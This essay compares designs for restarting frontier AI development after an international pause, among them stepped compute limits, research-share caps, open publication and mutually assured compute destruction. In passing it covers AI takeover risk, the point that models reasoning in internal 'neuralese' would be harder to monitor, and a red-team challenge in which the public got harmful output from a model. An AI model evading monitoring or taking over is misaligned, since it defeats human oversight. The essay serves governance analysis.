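A shared date is a fair procedure because it treats everyone equally, anyone can check it, and it needs no referee. Complaints about the gaps in compute and models are about the result, so a fair procedure does not answer them. Fixed ratios and payments to countries without frontier AI are meant to make the result fairer, and both are compatible with a shared date. Later deadlines for some countries, as in the Montreal Protocol, have the same aim but give up the shared date.

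The complaint that most states are excluded from the decision is about procedure, so equal rules under a shared date do not answer it. Those rules are equal only among the states that helped write them. Payments do not answer it either, because a state can receive a generous share of AI's benefits and still have had no vote on the risk.

The argument that no country would agree to resume training second is about feasibility. If it is right, a shared date may be the best that rivals can agree on, even if one of them gains much more from it. The loss of early warning is a safety problem, and it would remain even if the two countries had identical compute and models and an equal say in choosing the date.

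## How could a shared restart be designed to avoid a jump?

Everyone could restart on the same date without immediately using everything they had accumulated. After the restart, a treaty could raise a common limit in steps, or let each developer use only a small share of its chips for research. During the pause, it could also keep the stock of chips small or make all research public. Most of these designs restrict what developers do with chips they already have, so they work only while the agreement holds. If it collapses, the size of the jump depends mainly on how many chips exist. Nobody has tried any of these designs internationally, so the evidence comes from proposals, their supporters' estimates and calculations with Gan's formula.

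### Raising a common limit in steps

Finke imagines "a series of gradual increases" in the limit on training compute, each beginning a new phase of the agreement. Only the first increase would take effect on the shared restart date.

Suppose compute doubles every six months during a two-year pause, so the stock is 16 times as large at the end and keeps growing at the same rate. When training restarts, the limit on compute use starts at the pre-pause level and doubles every three months. After t months, the limit is 2^(t/3) times the pre-pause level, while the stock is 16 × 2^(t/6) times that level. The limit catches up with the stock after 24 months, when both are 256 times the pre-pause level. From then on, developers can use all their compute.

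The table varies the speed of the increases. The last column gives the takeoff period from Gan's formula.

| Limit doubles every | Reaches the stock after a 2-year pause (16-fold growth) | Reaches the stock after a 5-year pause (100-fold growth) | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Never | 10 years | 18 months |
| 4 months | 4 years | 4 years | 15 months |
| 3 months | 2 years | 2.5 years | 13 months |
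| 2 months | 1 year | 17 months | 11 months |

With no limit, the takeoff period would last 6.5 months after the two-year pause and 2.9 months after the five-year pause. Under any of these schedules, it would last equally long after both pauses, because developers would finish it before the limit rose to the full stock of compute. The size of the overhang therefore wouldn't affect the length of the takeoff period as long as the limit held.

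The calculation assumes that the limit covers all the compute a developer uses for capability research, but Finke's limit applies to the compute for training a single AI. Under that rule, a developer with 16 times as many chips could run 16 times as many experiments at once, which would speed up research even though no single run got larger. The treaty would therefore need to limit total research compute as well.

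The limit would also have to account for better methods, just as a training threshold would during the pause. If regulators wanted effective training compute to grow tenfold a year and methods improved sixfold, they would raise the limit on operations only 1.7-fold. If methods improved more than tenfold, they would have to lower it. They couldn't make this correction for methods that companies keep secret.

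Inspectors could enforce the limit much as they did during the pause. Deciding when the next increase is safe is harder. Finke describes one possible test, in which attackers with strong incentives spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Regulators who had raised the limit after the first result would have acted too soon. Companies would also work hard to meet whatever condition the treaty set, whether or not their models became safer. If the condition were an absence of AI incidents, someone who wanted to block the next increase could cause an incident.

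The parties might also disagree about every increase, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* found no procedure in Plan A for settling such disputes. Negotiators could reduce these disputes by agreeing in advance on the earliest date for each increase and on a rule that a failed safety test postpones the increase for everyone.

With a staged restart, the threat to stop cooperating still deters rivals from cheating after the shared date, because a country that starts early can lose the increases planned for later stages.

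### Using a smaller share of the chips

Another way to release the stock slowly is to limit the share of its compute that each developer spends on capability research. Gan shows how small this share would have to be for development to resume at its original pace. Suppose a lab restarts τ months late. Let x₀ be the share it would have used without the pause, K its compute, G the growth rate of that compute and u the months since it restarted. Then

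x₀ × e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

The left side is the research compute of the late lab, which has more chips but uses a smaller share of them. The right side is the research compute the lab would have used at that stage without a pause. Since the two are equal, the lab reaches every milestone exactly τ months late. Gan calls this the replay identity. If compute quadruples during a one-year pause, the share falls from one half to one eighth.

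The required share falls quickly as chips accumulate. After a two-year pause with 16-fold growth, it is about 3%, and after hundredfold growth it is 0.5%. If researchers return with methods that make research twice as productive, the share has to fall further, to a quarter of what the identity gives under Gan's square-root rule. Regulators who didn't know about those methods would set the share too high.

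The spare compute could go to safety research. In Gan's most cautious version, the lab spends a one-year pause using all its compute for safety. It then uses an eighth for development and the rest for safety until the takeoff period ends at month 30. Even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get nothing for those 30 months. In a less cautious version, the pause lasts 7.5 months and customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years, but this version depends on safety research being as productive as Gan assumes.

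A replay keeps the pause from making the rise steeper, but the original rise was already steep, and developers would still cover the upper half of the capability range in about three months. In Gan's scenario, the monthly hazard also doubles on the first day after development resumes, because it again includes step hazard, the danger of moving to stronger models. It starts from a low level, though, since the existing AI is still fairly weak and a year of safety research has reduced the danger.

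Gan assumes that labs follow the rule. A lab allowed to use an eighth of its compute for research could double its research speed by using half of it instead. To detect this, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, because counting them would not reveal it.

### A research cap instead of a full stop

AI companies could start keeping the necessary records before any treaty. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish how they divide their compute and then shift much of it away from capability research. In their example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think this delay is probably not enough to prevent an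 AI takeover, so they would use the year to set up a more durable agreement.

Gan's formula gives a similar figure. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% at the start of the takeoff period roughly halves research speed and delays the end of the period by about nine months. The delay is this short because the cap is a percentage of a growing stock of compute. If compute doubles every six months, then after about 13 months, 15% of it exceeds the research compute the company had before the cap. A percentage cap therefore slows development but doesn't hold it at any particular level.

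Lifting the cap would still cause a moderate jump. A company that went straight back from 15% to 64% would about double its research speed. After a two-year full stop with 16-fold growth in compute, it would resume at four times its old speed. Under the cap, its staff would also have kept training new models and learning from them. Regulators could also raise the percentage in steps.

In the version on the proposal's own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) explain how the checks would work:

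1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the time used.
2. AI systems and human reviewers classify each job as capability research or something else. Work that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capability research.
3. The company publishes the totals, for example every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as something else.
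4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Dean and Larsen say a company determined to cheat could get around these basic checks, for example by labeling capability research as safety work or running it on someone else's chips. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

If that means 6% of a company's compute, the audits would work much better for a 15% cap than for a tiny one. A company that hid 6% on top of its permitted 15% would do research about 1.2 times as fast as intended. After a hundredfold increase in chips, when the replay share is 0.5%, hiding the same 6% would make research 3.6 times as fast as intended, so the audits have to become more accurate as chips accumulate.

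Regulators could also delay the use of new models in AI research. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve the next one, and that its chief executive proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. These waits are short compared with the delay in Gan's model, where researchers have to use 21-month-old models to push back the end of the takeoff period by a year.

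In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly favour research caps over deployment lags but would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect in the long run. Lifland and colleagues developed their proposals for American companies but consider them promising for international use too. Rival governments would still need auditors they both trusted.

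### Making the research public

Plan A would have companies publish their training code and algorithms but keep their model weights and some data secret. On the restart date, no company could surprise its rivals with an algorithm it had hidden for years, and regulators would know how much the published methods had improved. Companies would also have less reason to look for better methods, because competitors could copy them.

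They would also have less reason to pay for safety research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the scenario, suggests large subsidies to make up for this. Another option is a temporary patent that lets the inventor of a safety technique deploy more capable models than its competitors.

The price of openness is that covert projects can read the research as well. The co-author compares three policies, assuming that half of all progress comes from training compute and half from algorithms and data:

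| Policy | Progress that covert projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Selected auditors see them and issue redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Researchers and auditors work in near-total isolation | 7% | 0% |

These are rough personal estimates, but they show that governments wanting outsiders to check AI safety have to accept that more of the know-how will leak.

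Openness would not necessarily make the jump smaller. In Plan A, companies publish what they discover and an international consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use, so a public stock of banned methods builds up. Forethought points out that a country that broke the deal could use them all almost at once. Publication would remove the private advantage, but many more developers could make the jump.

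### Plan A's growing stock of chips

Because published methods spread easily, Plan A tries to get most of its progress from additional chips, which inspectors can find and guard. The larger supply also lets developers choose safer but less efficient systems, such as today's models, which do much of their reasoning in written text that people can monitor. A model that reasoned in internal numbers, known as "neuralese", might need less compute for the same result but would be harder to check.

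In the scenario, the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe a cap-and-trade system, in which regulators set a total and participants can trade their shares of it, that holds growth to one doubling a year. At that pace, the stock would still grow 32-fold in five years.

Inspectors would have to find nearly all of the world's compute. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of compute is in data centres that countries could declare. If the other 1% stayed hidden while the total grew a hundredfold, the hidden share would grow to equal the entire original stock. The Plan A team's median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, and it thinks an American one could divert about the same. The co-author puts the chance that a covert project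 overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force everyone to act, at around 20%.

AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to make the growing stock of chips less dangerous. American companies would put nearly all their new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese companies would put theirs in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one country broke the deal, its rival could stop the messages and destroy the data centres. Both countries would then fall back on "cold storage", reserves of chips roughly in proportion to what they had before the deal.

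The location matters because neither country could easily defend its data centres there. The co-author expects each to destroy its own chips before the other could seize them, perhaps without any bombing. If the data centres were further from the rival, the two countries might fight over them or not bother to destroy them.

The countries hosting the data centres would have to agree. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes the entrepreneur Kyle Corbitt, who can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, especially when they would be easy targets for the United States. Zvi thinks this is one of the easier problems to solve if Canada earns enough from the deal.

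### The "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson of Forethought compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire outside its gates, then builds large structures out of dry tinder to study the fire. He estimates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On these estimates, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033 (25 times as fast), and less than a day if it broke down in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

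A commenter on Forethought's LessWrong version of the post objects that some steps can't be compressed this much. If researchers have to wait a week to see how an attempt turned out, more chips won't shorten the wait. Another commenter notes that AI systems can generate ideas far faster than developers can train new skills into them, so training could remain the bottleneck. These objections make the one-day figure very doubtful. A rise over several weeks is harder to rule out, and it would still leave governments little time to respond.

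The extra speed would do most harm if AI was otherwise fairly safe. Davidson notes that making an intelligence explosion faster adds little risk if it would almost certainly cause human extinction anyway. But if the risk without a deal was only 10%, because a shortage of compute ruled out an explosion, a failed deal could create the danger it was meant to avoid. The compute overhang also makes the deal less stable. If a secret project could win within a week, each country has a reason to strike before its rival does.

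Davidson doubts that the threat of destruction would solve this, for three reasons. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, by which time the cheat could have copied its models and methods elsewhere. The cheat could also defend its data centres or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism. Most importantly, the other country might decide not to act. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China could expect to lose its own, whereas both countries would keep theirs if China joined the race instead. To stop a quick recovery, each country would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robot industry, which by then would make up much of that country's economy.

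China would have a further reason to hesitate before carrying out the threat. Plan A gives China 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States 35%. The cold-storage reserves follow the older split of 8% and 80%, so the destruction would leave China with a tenth of America's compute instead of more than half. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then start a war.

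*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts much of the objection. The post says that if the deal breaks down when the world has too much compute, the result could easily be worse than no slowdown at all, so countries have to prepare to destroy the chips. It also reports that another member of the author's team puts the chance of the deal breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years at about 50%. Governments would therefore quite likely have to use their plan for destroying the chips.

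Putting the data centres close to the rival answers part of Davidson's doubt about whether a country could destroy them, but does less to show that the country would choose to. The other country still has to act first, because a cheat has no reason to destroy its own data centres until someone threatens to seize them.

The co-author still expects a well-run Plan A to do much better than simpler policies. They give it a 95% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50% for a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps and 20% for no slowdown. The 95% assumes the plan is carried out well for ten years, so it is not the chance of success on the day countries sign.

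### Freezing or dismantling the chip industry

Davidson prefers the opposite of Plan A. The treaty would ban new AI chips and factories, and developers would progress slowly through better software. If this proved too dangerous, governments could later allow more chips. Switching in the other direction would be much harder because governments would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but would start with software because that choice is easier to reverse.

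Software is harder to control. A reader who replied to Forethought worried that someone might discover a new kind of AI that learns from far less data, which would make progress much less predictable. The reader also doubted that the American and Chinese governments could agree on which research to allow. Davidson suggests encouraging methods that work only with large amounts of compute, which would be of little use to a small covert project.

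Some people would go further and dismantle the chip supply chain. Governments would destroy many of the existing AI chips, the most advanced factories and the lithography machines that print the chips' circuits, then disperse the teams that know how to build them. Inspectors would probably find a new chip factory more easily than a forbidden algorithm. The researchers who drafted the MIRI treaty estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, so nobody could begin an all-out race right after the agreement failed.

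But hidden chips become much more valuable once almost all the others have been dismantled. If a country concealed 0.5% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, it would have about 80,000. In three months, these could perform around 6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train. If training methods became three times as efficient each year for five years, the hidden chips could then match what 19 million could train today, which is more than the whole world had at the start of 2026. Dismantling therefore needs strict limits on research too, or a small amount of cheating could eventually give one country a decisive lead.

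It would also harm users of existing AI models and other industries that need advanced chips far more than a freeze would. Zvi quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down completely. If Davidson is right about the chips, those leaders would have many more of them to destroy by then.

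### If the agreement collapses

Stepped limits, research caps and waiting periods work only while developers obey them. But the longer a staged restart has run, the smaller the jump if it collapses. In the two-year example, the limit starts at a sixteenth of the compute stock and reaches a quarter after 12 months. If the agreement collapsed then, developers could increase their research compute fourfold, compared with 16-fold at the start. Published methods would stay public, which would keep rivals closer together but wouldn't slow any of them.

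Limits on the number of chips still slow developers after an agreement collapses, because building more chips takes time. The table shows how long the takeoff period would last in Gan's formula if the agreement collapsed after a five-year pause and compute then doubled every six months. Neither the formula nor the table accounts for methods that researchers had stored up.

| Chips during the pause | Stock at the collapse | Takeoff period |
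|---|---|---|
| Governments destroy half and allow no new ones | 0.5 times | 22 months |
| The stock stays frozen | 1 time | 18 months |
| The stock grows 10% a year | 1.6 times | 15 months |
| Chip sales stay flat | 5.6 times | 10 months |
| The stock doubles every year | 32 times | 5 months |
| The stock doubles every nine months | 100 times | 3 months |

The first row understates the effect of also dismantling the factories. If half the chips were gone and nobody could make more, the takeoff period would last almost four years.

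Mutually assured compute destruction is the only one of these designs meant to take effect when the agreement fails. If it worked, it could move the world from the bottom of the table towards the top within days. But a government would have to be willing to destroy much of its rival's economy and lose much of its own, when it might prefer to race. A ban on new chips requires no such decision during the crisis, but governments have to give up the chips years earlier, while the agreement still seems to be working.
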